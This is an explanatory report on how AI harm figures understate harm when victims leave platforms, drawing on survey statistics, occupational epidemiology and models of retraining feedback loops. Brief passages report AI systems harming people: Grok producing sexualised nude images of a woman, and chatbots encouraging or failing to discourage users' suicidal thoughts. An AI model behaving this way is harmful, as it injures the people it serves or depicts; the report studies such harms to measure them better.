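# Measuring AI harms when harmed people leave the platforms being measured

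## Who goes missing when AI harm is counted?

Figures on AI harm estimate how many people an AI system, or an online platform that runs on AI, has hurt over some period. Researchers, companies and regulators build them mainly from user surveys, user complaints, usage logs, and incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These sources all depend on people still using the service or having reported the harm, but people whom a service has hurt may leave without reporting it. If enough of them leave, the figure can fall even though nobody is safer. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias.

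*Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that around 2021 Ashley Suarez, a model and influencer from Florida, found material she had shot of herself at her family's home reposted on Instagram with a different face on her body. This is face-swapping, a form of deepfake (a synthetic image or video that passes for real). She told her parents, called the police and reported the content to Instagram. None of it worked, so she deleted her social media accounts and began seeing a therapist. An impostor later used altered pictures of her to collect gifts from fans and make money from pornography.

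If Instagram had surveyed its users the week after Suarez left, it would have missed her, because it would have drawn the sample from existing accounts. The usage logs would show a last login and then nothing, just as they would for somebody who got bored. The complaint count would include the report she filed before leaving, but nothing about whatever appeared afterwards. A woman who deleted her account without filing a report would be missing from both the survey and the complaint count, and the logs would not show why she left. A survey in 2024 could have reached Suarez only because she had come back. By then she had nearly 500,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok.

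### Which harms, and whose users

Abusive synthetic images are the most obvious of the AI harms at issue. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a woman named Julie who, in early 2026, would open the replies on her X profile and find nude images of herself in sexualised poses, generated by the chatbot Grok. Recommenders, the software that picks what each user sees next, can also do harm by showing an abusive post to thousands of people who would never have looked for it. Automated moderation errs both by removing lawful posts and by leaving abuse up. The head of Takedowns.AI, a firm that searches the internet for stolen and altered images of its clients, told Sternlicht that Meta's automated system had missed many face-swaps, which his staff then had to flag by hand.

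Chatbot replies can also hurt the person reading them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its worked example conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

These harms differ in whether the victim uses the product. A person hurt by a chatbot is its user, and the company holds the transcript. When someone makes an abusive synthetic image, the user is the abuser, and the image generator's logs record whoever typed the request. A survey of the generator's customers could reach many perpetrators and no victims, unless a victim was also a customer. Before asking who is missing from "the users", a study has to specify which product's users it means.

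### Prevalence, exposure and the people a survey fails to reach

Prevalence is the share of a stated population affected by a harm in a stated period. The choice of population affects whether people who left are counted. For example, a population of women who held an account at any time in the past year includes everyone who left during that year, but a population of women with an active account on the first of June does not. The population can also be views of content, in which case prevalence is the share of views that were of harmful content, and people contribute no views after they leave.

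Counting harm also requires defining it. Slaughter and Newman (2022), in *New Frontiers*, point out that some studies of online harassment ask a single direct question while others present a checklist of up to twenty behaviours, so a gap between two populations may come from differences in the questionnaires. Their own definition covers any aggression or offensive behaviour between people over electronic media. It drops three conditions that earlier definitions took from research on school bullying: that the perpetrator meant harm, repeated the behaviour, and had more power than the victim. This seems right for counting, because respondents can report what happened to them but usually cannot say what an anonymous stranger intended.

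Telling a more dangerous system from a more popular one requires a measure of exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They note that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how much people use the system, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They propose stating every count as the number of events per period among a specified group of subjects with a specified opportunity for harm.

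Someone who leaves a platform drops out of both the count of people harmed and the count of people exposed. If harmed people leave at a higher rate than everyone else, the measured harm rate falls by an amount that depends on relative retention, which is the chance that a harmed person stays divided by the chance that an unharmed person stays. Leaving does not always end exposure. Closing an account shuts off the recommender's feed, but an abusive image may still be accessible elsewhere, since Slaughter and Newman observe that harassment can stay visible through search engines and social media for years.

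Suarez is missing from the imagined survey above because she was not on the list from which the company would have drawn its sample (the sampling frame). This gap in coverage differs from what survey researchers call nonresponse, when a person is selected but does not answer, and attrition, when a person drops out between one measurement and the next. It is easy to overlook because a survey's response rate is calculated only from people on the list, so a survey could have a ninety per cent response rate and include no leavers at all.

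### Four kinds of missing person

Exit means closing an account or ceasing to use a service. Stayers are people still using the service when the measurement takes place, and leavers are people who have left. Suarez was a leaver for a time. Surveys of current users miss leavers, and the service's logs stop covering them after their last login. Leavers also mostly stop complaining, since they no longer see what people post about them there. A survey of the general population can still include them if it asks about services people used to use. But no later survey can reach the people described in news stories and lawsuits who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot.

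Silence means staying on a service while posting less, hiding, or not reporting harm. It covers two groups of people, who are missing from different counts.

People who lock their profiles, stop writing about politics, or only read after being harassed still count as active users in the logs. Abusers then have fewer posts to reply to, so counts of abusive content go down. Even surveys that reach these people can mislead, because someone who has given up whatever attracted the harassment may truthfully say that nobody harassed her in the past month.

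What has happened to her is usually called a chilling effect. Here the term means that people hold back from lawful speech or activity because they fear the consequences. It comes from American free-speech law, where Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the standard account, in which fear of punishment deters people from taking part in an activity. Youn (2013) keeps to the constitutional sense, where the deterrent is a government action. That is too narrow for online abuse, since targets mostly fear more abuse, which doesn't have to involve the government.

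Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that the standard account also gets the psychology wrong. In Penney's view, chilled people are conforming. When they are unsure how others will react, or know that somebody may be watching, they look at what other people do and do the same. Personal threats are especially effective because they are specific and feel close at hand. Chilled people therefore often keep talking, but more blandly. In 2013 the law professor Eric Posner doubted that state surveillance chilled anybody, because Americans had not become less politically active. Penney replies that continued activity does not show that nobody was chilled. Relying on activity logs can lead to the same mistake, because they record that a woman posted but not what she decided not to post.

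People can also fall silent before they leave. In the later *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney describes the case of Stephanie Feldman, a novelist and editor. Someone impersonated her on Twitter using only a photo and a login, without needing AI. After months of threats, she was censoring her own writing and was too frightened to promote a book she had edited. She withdrew from social media, and then from the internet altogether.

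A harmed person who never reports may look normal in the logs because she keeps her account and posts as before. Complaint counts miss her, and incident databases usually do too, because a case can reach one only after somebody tells a journalist, a court or a regulator. UN Women's *When justice fails* (2026) imagines a deepfake victim wondering whom to report to. Children depend even more on others to report for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that every one had come through a third party and none from a child's own account. Harm to chatbot users is also hard to count because it happens in private and there may be no witness. A well-designed anonymous survey is the best way to measure harm to people who never report, which is why Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and company data over incident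 reports for very common or very private harms.

Finally, some victims were never users. Winsome Marketing's *Marco Rubio Impersonated by AI to Foreign Officials*, a marketing firm's blog post, relays a BBC story about a woman with no social media presence. A man used her photographs to invent an online persona called "Archi" and used AI tools to produce adult content for paying subscribers. No survey of a platform's users could have included her, and she had no account whose logs might show a change. An incident database could have included her case, because the news covered it. Sternlicht mentions a larger group in the same position, people without profiles whose friends and relatives have posted pictures of their faces. A survey of the general population would reach them, but they could report only the images they knew about.

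One person can belong to several of these groups at different times, as Feldman did, so a count of "leavers" makes little sense without a date and a service.

### Rubin: what an absence depends on

Whether missing people distort an estimate depends on why they are missing. The usual classification of these reasons grew out of a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. In a survey that asks women whether anyone harassed them online in the past month, $Y$ is a woman's true answer, $X$ is what the surveyor knows about every woman on the list whether or not she replies (her age and country, say), and $R$ is 1 if her answer arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

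Data are missing completely at random when $R$ has nothing to do with either:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$$

If a server fault deleted a random tenth of a survey's replies, the estimate would be less precise, but the loss would not systematically push it up or down.

"Missing at random" is an unfortunate name, because here the absence does follow a pattern. It depends on $X$, and once $X$ is fixed it no longer depends on $Y$:

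$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

If women under 25 reply to a survey half as often as older women and suffer more harassment, the raw harassment rate will be too low. But if harassed and unharassed women of the same age reply equally often, the surveyor can correct the rate by counting each respondent under 25 twice.

Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. Suppose two 23-year-old women live in the same country. A stranger posts a sexual deepfake of one, and she closes her account because of it before a survey about such abuse goes out. The other stays and replies. Giving double weight to the 23-year-olds who reply does not correct for the first woman's absence, because they differ from her in the experience the survey measures.

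The surveyor cannot tell from the replies in hand which of the last two situations applies, because checking would require the missing answers. Adding to $X$ can change the situation. If the platform had recorded the abusive messages each owner of a closed account received before closing it, women with similar records might be comparable, and the missing answers could be missing at random given those records. Rubin's scheme also assumes a list of people who should have answered. The woman behind "Archi" was never on the list for a survey of the platform's users, so she is not missing data in Rubin's sense.

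### Hirschman: complaints contain only voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how firms and other organisations find out that they are getting worse. Their customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, discourages people from leaving and gives protest time to work, though Hirschman allowed that loyal members sometimes suffer in silence.

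Complaint data include only the harms that people report. Incident databases include only the complaints that reached the press, a court or some other public source. People leaving a platform show up, if anywhere, in the number of accounts, where new users offset the loss. A platform that loses ten thousand harassed women and gains twenty thousand new users can report growth.

Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality tend to be the most energetic complainers, and are likely to leave first when they have somewhere else to go. A falling complaint count can therefore mean either that a service has improved or that its most energetic complainers have left.

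Complaining to a platform can be expensive, too. Some weeks after deleting her accounts, Suarez hired Takedowns.AI, which cost her family $2,000 to $3,000 a month. When the firm reported the impostor, Instagram replied that it was not clear the firm had the authority to do so, and it gave the same answer after the firm followed its instructions. The firm then threatened the impostor with legal action, and the account was gone within days. Sternlicht does not establish whether the impostor deleted it, but if so, Instagram's removal figures would not include the case.

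Leaving also helps the target of a deepfake less than it helps a customer who switches shops. If a woman closes her account, the people who stayed can still see the picture. Hirschman discussed a similar limit in public education. Parents can move their child to a private school, but they still live among people educated in public schools.

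## How far can departures distort a measured harm rate?

A platform that surveys its current users measures the harm rate among people who stayed. Judging the platform usually requires the rate among everyone who was there when the harm happened. A short formula relates the two rates.

### The odds rule

Suppose that $N$ people use a platform at the start of a period and that a share $p$ of them suffer some harm before it ends. A harmed person has a chance $s_H$ of still being there when the survey goes out, and an unharmed person has a chance $s_U$. On average, $N p s_H$ harmed people and $N(1-p)s_U$ unharmed people remain. If $q$ is the harm rate among these stayers, then

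$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s_H}{s_U}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of harm among stayers, or the number of harmed stayers per unharmed stayer. It equals the true odds times relative retention, $s_H/s_U$. Platform size cancels out. The harm rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Imagine a platform with 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Over six months, other users abuse 200 of the women and 50 of the men, so the true rate is 250 in 2,000, or 12.5%. By the end, half of the abused users have left, and so have 10% of the others. (The departure rates are hypothetical.)

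| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the platform at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Abused | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Abused and still there | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Not abused and still there | 720 | 855 | 1,575 |
| All stayers | 820 | 880 | 1,700 |

If every stayer truthfully answers a survey about those six months, 125 of 1,700 will report abuse. That is 7.4%, about two fifths below the true rate of 12.5%. The odds rule gives the same result. The true odds are 250 to 1,750, or 1/7, and relative retention is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.079, which is a rate of 7.4%.

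The distortion depends much less on how many users leave than on whether harmed and unharmed users leave at different rates. A survey could still give an accurate harm rate after nine tenths of a platform's users had left, provided both groups left at the same rate. If the rates differ, the measurement can be very wrong even when few users leave. Suppose 1% of users suffer a harm, 60% of those people leave, and 0.5% of everybody else leaves. Only about 1.1% of users have left, but a survey of those who remain would find a harm rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

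| Relative retention | Measured rate if the truth is 1% | if it is 12.5% | if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 11.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.56 | 0.6% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 20.0% |

For rare harms, the measured rate shrinks almost in proportion to relative retention, because odds and rates are nearly equal when both are small. You can't tell from the survey's answers which row of the table applies. A measured rate of 7.4% is consistent with a true rate of 7.4% if there was no selective departure, 12.5% if relative retention was 0.56, or 24% if it was 0.25.

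### The next period

So far the survey has covered a period when the leavers were still present. Now suppose the next six months begin with the 1,700 stayers and nobody joins. The harm rate for those months depends on how abusers pick their targets.

If the same people are always the targets, the 125 abused users who stayed are abused again and nobody else is. The rate for the new period is 125 in 1,700, or 7.4%, down from 12.5%. This figure is accurate for the people now on the platform, but no one who stayed is safer than before. The rate fell only because 125 targets gave up their accounts. If half of the remaining targets and 10% of the other users leave every six months, the rate drops to 4.2% in the third period and 2.4% in the fourth.

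If risk depends only on sex, so that every woman has a 20% chance of abuse and every man a 5% chance whatever happened to them before, the rate barely changes. The expected number of victims is 20% of 820 women plus 5% of 880 men, which is 208 of 1,700 people, or 12.2%.

Most real abuse is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a person who has been abused once has a 60% chance of being abused again, and everyone else's risk is set so that the overall rate would have stayed at 12.5% had nobody left. The rate among stayers is then 9.7%. Departures could also raise the rate. If abusers replace the targets they have lost and still abuse 250 people, it is 14.7%.

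All of these cases follow from one formula. Let $r$ be a person's own risk in the next period, and let $S$ be 1 if the person stays and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{rate among stayers} = \bar{r} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,S)}{\bar{S}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average risk of everybody who was there at the start and $\bar{S}$ is the share who stayed. Departures lower the rate to the extent that the people at most risk are the ones who go. When targeting is persistent, having been abused tells you almost everything about $r$, and it also drives the leaving, so the covariance is large. When risk depends only on sex, the covariance is tiny, because sex is a poor guide to who left. In the example, 18% of women and 12% of men leave, and women's share of the platform falls from 50% to 48%.

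This is why persistent targeting matters more than group averages. Under the sex-only rule, the rate would fall only to 10.4% even if half of all women, abused or not, and 10% of men left. The persistent case produces a much larger fall with half as many departures. A company that finds its mix of women and men nearly unchanged therefore can't conclude that departures haven't affected its harm figures, because most of the sorting may have happened within each sex. For the same reason, weighting the survey to restore the original mix would do little to correct those figures.

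Keeping leavers in the calculation does not help if the analyst records them as unharmed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on a social media platform, counts users who left as viewing and sharing zero toxic posts. That is reasonable for studying what people do on the platform, and the study also checks whether leavers differed from stayers. But it would be misleading as a measure of harm, because someone who quit in disgust would count as unharmed. In the example above, counting leavers this way would put the second-period rate at 125 in 2,000, or 6.3%, even lower than the rate among stayers.

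### When the measured rate is too high

Relative retention can exceed one. Suppose that 10% of the abused users leave and half of the others do, perhaps because a rival service attracts casual users while people who earn their living from their followers stay despite the abuse. A survey of the remaining users then finds 225 victims among 1,100 people, or 20.5%, although the true rate is 12.5%.

Badly treated people can also have good reason to stay. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot (2026) studied BlaBlaCar, a French service on which drivers sell seats on long car journeys. Passengers see each driver's name and photo before they book. New drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than similar drivers from the majority, but the gap nearly vanished after about twenty reviews, so a minority driver who quit early would have left before the disadvantage faded.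 Lambin and Palikot estimate that, to collect good reviews, minority newcomers priced seats 7.2% below the level that would have maximised their immediate profit, compared with 4.7% for other newcomers.

The gap could also have shrunk because the worst-treated drivers left the platform, rather than because passengers read the reviews. A railway strike in 2018 helps separate these explanations, because it sent passengers to BlaBlaCar and let some drivers collect reviews faster. Drivers who drove on a strike day earned more afterwards, and the gain was 61% larger for minority drivers, which suggests that the reviews themselves caused much of the narrowing.

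Survey response can also push the measured harm rate up. It adds a factor to the odds rule, so the odds of harm among respondents equal the true odds times relative retention times relative response (the chance that a harmed stayer answers, divided by the chance that an unharmed stayer does).

An invitation that mentions harassment might well appeal most to people who have experienced it. If 60% of the abused users who stayed in the example reply and 30% of the other stayers do, the survey finds a rate of 13.7%, slightly above the truth. If victims were 1.8 times as likely as others to reply, the errors from departures and uneven response would cancel exactly. A survey that is accurate by luck in this way may not be accurate the following year. If more victims leave and response rates stay the same, the measured rate falls.

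### Workers who are too ill to be at work

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem in workplaces. Shah (2009), in *Healthy worker effect phenomenon*, traces it to William Ogle, who noticed in 1885 that people in physically demanding occupations had lower death rates than people in easier ones. Employers tend to hire healthy people, and unhealthy people tend to leave. Shah gives the example of a 1965 study of British gas workers, in which workers with no exposure to the fumes died at 84% of the rate expected from national figures and heavily exposed workers at 105%. Heavy exposure looks almost harmless when compared with the national rate, even though heavily exposed workers had a death rate 25% higher than their unexposed colleagues.

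That comparison accounts for hiring, but not for leaving. Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto (1994), in *The Evolving Concept of the Healthy Worker Survivor Effect*, describe a continuing selection process in which workers who stay tend to be healthier than those who leave. This generally makes a harmful exposure look less harmful, and it is a bigger problem when the true effect is subtle. Comparing workers with one another does not reliably remove the bias, because the selection happens inside the workforce. People whom the dust makes ill leave, so the workers with the most years of exposure are those who could tolerate it. Comparing a platform's heavy users with its light users can mislead for the same reason.

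*Comparison of respiratory morbidity between present and ex-workers of quartz crushing units* (Tiwari, Narain and colleagues, 2010), a small study from Gujarat, India, shows how much a survey can miss when it covers only current workers. It examined current and former workers who ground quartz into powder, a job that exposed them to silica dust and so to silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Among 182 current workers it found one case of silicosis. Among 134 former workers living in a neighbouring village it found 24 cases, and another 33 of silicosis combined with tuberculosis. A health survey of the factories alone would have found a rate of about 0.5%, compared with 43% among the former workers.

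Only part of this gap comes from sick people leaving. The former workers had done the job for 2.7 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for the current workers, 70% of whom had been there for less than a year. Factory owners had begun to replace workers frequently, and new machinery had cut the dust. The owners also brought the current workers to be examined and might have preferred to send healthy ones, but they had little room to choose because the study covered 182 of the 185 people employed. The odds rule can't be applied in reverse here because the study does not give the total number of people who had left.

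Longer exposure is a less likely explanation at an American popcorn factory where a butter-flavouring chemical damaged workers' lungs. *Increased Respiratory Disease Mortality at a Microwave Popcorn Production Facility* compares 155 former workers with 136 people employed there in November 2000. The former workers had much lower total exposure, but chest symptoms were 14–24% more common among them. Breathing tests gave abnormal results about equally often in the two groups. A questionnaire given only to current staff would have understated how common symptoms were, while breathing tests of the same staff would have been fairly accurate. The size of the error can depend on which harm one measures, even at the same site with the same leavers.

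Correcting for departures can change a study's conclusion. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, followed 93,918 South Korean medical workers who used radiation. A standard regression gave exposed men a death rate 1.26 times that of unexposed men, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.86, which is compatible with no effect. G-estimation, which allows for the fact that past exposure affects who stays in the job and staying affects later exposure, gave a ratio of 2.55 (1.97 to 3.23). Correction doesn't always raise the estimate. Among women it fell from 2.12 to 0.72, but only 227 of them died and both intervals are wide.

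*Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers* sets out three links that have to hold for the bias to arise: past exposure affects whether someone is still employed, employment affects later exposure, and employment status is associated with the health outcome. On a platform, one can investigate whether abuse affects who stays, whether staying leads to more abuse, and whether people who stay and people who leave differ in how badly they are hurt.

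Researchers have not routinely corrected for healthy worker survivor bias, although methods for doing so exist. *Evolving Methods for Inference in the Presence of Healthy Worker Survivor Bias* (2015) reports that the bias can reverse an estimated effect and that occupational epidemiologists had not widely adopted the methods that control it. A later review of research on medical radiation workers, *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, found that only three studies (18.8%) had tried to address the bias, none adequately, although every study in the review met the criteria for high quality.

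### Systems that learn from whoever remains

In the examples above, the people who stay face the same dangers as before. With machine-learning systems, departures can increase the harm to those who stay, because developers often retrain the systems on data from current users. If a speech recogniser keeps mishearing people with a minority accent and they give up on it, the next version learns from fewer such voices and may do worse on them. The harm here is poor service for some people, rather than abuse by other users.

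Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process. Users belong to groups, and the developer does not know who belongs to which. In each round, the number of users in group $k$ changes according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\right) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users from the group, $\mathcal{R}_k(\theta)$ is the group's average error (or "loss") under the current model $\theta$, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at a given level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The developer then retrains the model to minimise the average error over all its current users, and the next round begins.

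In one simulation, two groups started at the same size, with the same number of newcomers each round and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the other group a little, which drove out a few more people from the smaller one, and the cycle repeated. After 500 rounds, hardly any of the data came from the smaller group, and the model served that group badly.

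A simpler example in the same paper shows how departures affect measured error. Half of the users want the answer $-1$ and half want $1$. The system must give everyone the same answer $\theta$, and each user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the answer they want. With equal groups, the best answer is 0 and everybody's loss is 1. If the first group shrinks to 10% of users, the best answer becomes 0.8. The loss is then 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, and the average over current users is 0.36. In the persistent-targeting example, the rate fell and nobody was safer. Here, the company's measured error falls by almost two thirds while the loss for the remaining minority users more than triples.

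Hashimoto and colleagues' main result is a condition under which an equal state cannot last. With $K$ groups of equal size and equal error $\mathcal{R}$, the state is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{1-\nu(\mathcal{R})}{-\nu'(\mathcal{R})/K}$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts error from one group to another. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of each group's error ($\nabla L$) and the curvature of the average error ($H$). The right-hand side is small when a slight increase in error makes many more people leave. In the two-answer example, if the share who stay is $e^{-\mathcal{R}}$, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so any small disturbance grows.

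The model assumes that users decide independently, that a group's retention depends only on its average error and falls steadily as the error rises, and that newcomers arrive at a constant rate however badly the service treats people like them. The last assumption is probably too optimistic, because fewer people may join a service that their friends have abandoned.

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the observed mix. In effect, it ignores users who are already well served and gives extra weight to those with large errors. It needs no group labels, only a lower limit on the smallest group's share. In the simulation, it kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. But it can only weight people who are in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that if a group's share goes to zero, no algorithm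 can control the harm to it.

They also tested the idea on text autocomplete with 1,000 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, and then reported whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, the share who said they would continue rose from 0.7 with ordinary training to 0.85 with the robust method. This is some evidence that a better model for a minority keeps more of its users. But the participants were assigned a dialect to type, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from survey answers instead of observing whether people left.

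### Fairness rules that don't keep people

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) found in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that several common fairness requirements don't stop the spiral. Their model has two groups and a decision-maker who minimises average error subject to a fairness rule. As before, the next round's users are those who stay plus a constant number of newcomers.

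Zhang and colleagues' central assumption is a "monotonicity condition", under which a rise in a group's share of users shifts decisions in its favour, raising its retention and lowering the other group's. If the condition holds, and both groups start out growing and with sizes in proportion to their numbers of newcomers, then once a group's share begins to fall it keeps falling. They proved that the condition holds under three fairness rules, which require the same cut-off for both groups, the same rate of false positives, or the same rate of positive decisions. Requiring equal error in both groups keeps their shares stable, but only if error is what makes people leave. Their experiments used synthetic data and a standard dataset on incomes, and the researchers chose the rule for departures themselves because the income data contained none.

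Their formula for where the shares end up also applies to the abuse example, if the targets are always the same people. In the long run,

$$\frac{\text{share of group } a}{\text{share of group } b} = \frac{\beta_a}{\beta_b}\times\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a}$$

where $\beta$ is a group's number of newcomers per round and $\pi$ its retention rate. Suppose that one newcomer in eight is somebody whom abusers will target, that half of the targets leave every six months, and that 10% of everyone else does. The odds settle at $1/7 \times 0.1/0.5$, which means that about 2.8% of the people on the platform at any time are targets. A growing or stable platform could therefore report a rate of 2.8% year after year while one in eight of the people who join it are abused.

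### Tests and extensions since 2025

The best recent test, *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), uses records of people who actually left a commercial music service. It analysed about 410 million interactions and counted users as gone after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Niche listeners were therefore about two thirds as likely to stay, so a survey of the remaining listeners would understate the odds of having niche tastes by about a third. We can be less sure that bad recommendations drove the niche listeners out, since people with unusual tastes may have other reasons to leave.

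Shashidhar and colleagues model a majority and a minority of users, with a recommender that adapts much faster than users change their habits. If the majority's share exceeds a threshold, the minority eventually disengages completely. The threshold changes with the number of users, so early trends can mislead. In one simulation, use first rose in both groups because the majority's share (0.5) was below the threshold (0.532). As more people joined, the threshold fell to 0.49 and the minority gradually left. When fitted to the music data, the model predicted that niche listeners would leave, matching the observed pattern. But this match doesn't show that the service got worse for niche listeners because others like them had left, as a spiral would require.

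Recent work also questions whether groups are the right unit of analysis. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), on services that match users with one another, argues that fair exposure is at best a rough proxy for retaining users, because the amount each person needs to stay varies so much. A rule that equalises average error between two groups could still lose the worst-served people in each.

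Length of membership matters too. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of a political forum on Reddit, found that new and peripheral users were at the greatest risk of leaving early. It warns that models predicting people's future opinions are misleading unless they account for who stays. If abuse also drives out newcomers first, a survey of established members would miss much of the abuse, even if long-standing users rarely leave.

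People who leave one service often join another, but the older models omit this. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) modelled several competing platforms. With probability $\tau$, a user picks the platform they inherently prefer, and otherwise the one that serves them best. Each platform learns only from the users who pick it. They proved that when $\tau$ is at least one half, there are markets in which a platform settles on a model with arbitrarily large error over the whole population, even though a model that serves everybody well exists. In the example they construct, the platform's error on its own users is zero. They call this the overspecialisation trap. People whom the platform serves badly don't use it, so it has no data from which to learn to serve them better.

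Their remedy is for a platform to query its rivals' models and train on the answers, which works if the rivals it queries are good enough. The same logic supports looking for leavers on the services they moved to, although querying a rival's model can't reveal how many people a platform has hurt. The theorem shows only that such markets are possible. In partly synthetic experiments on film ratings, census records and product reviews, ordinary training left some competing models stuck with poor accuracy, and training on rivals' answers closed the gap.

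## What do women say about withdrawing from online spaces?

How much departures distort a harm rate depends on how much more likely harmed people are to leave than everyone else. The most direct way to find out is to ask people what they did after somebody abused them, as several organisations have done, mostly with women and girls. Nearly all of them counted people who stayed but limited what they did online, while far fewer counted people who left, and two of the best-known figures combine the two groups.

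### Women in public life

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent international figures. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned the survey, which ran in five languages from 27 August to 13 November 2025. The 641 respondents were women from 119 countries who worked as journalists, human rights defenders, activists, writers and other public communicators.

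Respondents could choose more than one answer to the prompt "I have reacted in the following ways to the online violence I experience". Of these respondents, 41% said they censored themselves on social media, and 19% said they censored themselves at work. On other questions, 12% reported that someone had shared personal images of them without consent, and 6% reported deepfakes or other manipulated images. A quarter had gone to the police, and 15% had taken legal action.

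Among the women who had reported abuse to the police, 24% said that officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects in public or moving to a less visible job. This is only about 40 women, but it suggests that the police response, as well as the abuse, leads some women to withdraw.

Posetti and colleagues used purposive sampling, which means choosing people because they belong to the group under study, and snowballing, in which people who receive a questionnaire pass it on to others like them. UN Women, UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency) and the International Center for Journalists distributed the questionnaire through networks they trusted, including groups that work on journalists' safety. This is a sensible way to reach activists in 119 countries, since there is no complete list of them to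 sample at random. But nobody knows how likely any given woman was to receive the questionnaire, so the 41% has no meaningful margin of error and is not an estimate for all women journalists or activists. The researchers write that the results are not generalisable, although they expect many of the patterns to apply more widely.

The survey shows that self-censorship is common among women in public life who are in touch with these organisations, and that it isn't limited to one profession. In the survey, 43% of activists and human rights defenders, 45% of journalists and 50% of writers and other communicators reported it. The differences are too small to mean much, as only 121 writers and other communicators answered.

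The networks probably distort the figures in both directions. Groups that work on journalists' safety know many women who have been attacked, which would push the figures up. But a woman who has given up journalism or activism may have dropped off the mailing lists, so the survey could miss the people who withdrew most completely. It did reach at least one such woman, a journalist and community organiser who had resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, and who was living on rice porridge.

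For ethical reasons, respondents could skip most questions. The researchers left out anyone who had skipped a key question, which cut the sample from 1,588 valid responses to 874 (the 641 women, 210 men and 23 others). The 41% may be too low if women with the worst experiences found some questions too painful to answer, or too high if people with little to report gave up halfway.

The most alarming result is a rise in the share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media, from 30% of 714 respondents in 2020 to 45% of 351 in 2025. Posetti and colleagues ran a two-proportion z-test and found that chance alone would produce so large a gap between two random samples from the same population less than once in a thousand times. However, neither sample was random, and the test can't detect a change in the kind of woman who received the questionnaire. The organisers invited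 people from the 2020 survey to take part again, but the comparison does not follow individual women over time.

The wording of the question also changed. According to Poynter (2021), an American journalism institute, the 2020 question was about how online violence affected respondents' journalism and their dealings with sources and audiences, while the 2025 question was about their reactions in general. A reporter who had stopped mentioning politics on her personal account might have thought this irrelevant to the 2020 question but reported it in 2025.

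Over the same five years, the share of women journalists who had gone to the police rose from 11% to 22%, and the share who had taken legal action rose from 8% to 14%. All three increases could mean that abuse got worse, or that the second survey happened to reach more women who had suffered serious abuse. Self-censorship probably did increase, because AI tools made sexual fakes much easier to produce during those years, but the rise of 15 percentage points is not a reliable measure of how much.

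Both surveys give less coverage to women leaving online spaces. Poynter reports that 20% of the women journalists surveyed in 2020 described withdrawing from all online interaction. *Tipping point* gives no such figure for 2025, so it can't show whether more women are leaving.

### British women and men

Finding out whether women withdraw more than men requires surveying both. Stevens, Enock and colleagues did this for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and reported the results in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (2024). In June 2023, they recruited 1,992 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The comparisons cover 1,010 women and 965 men.

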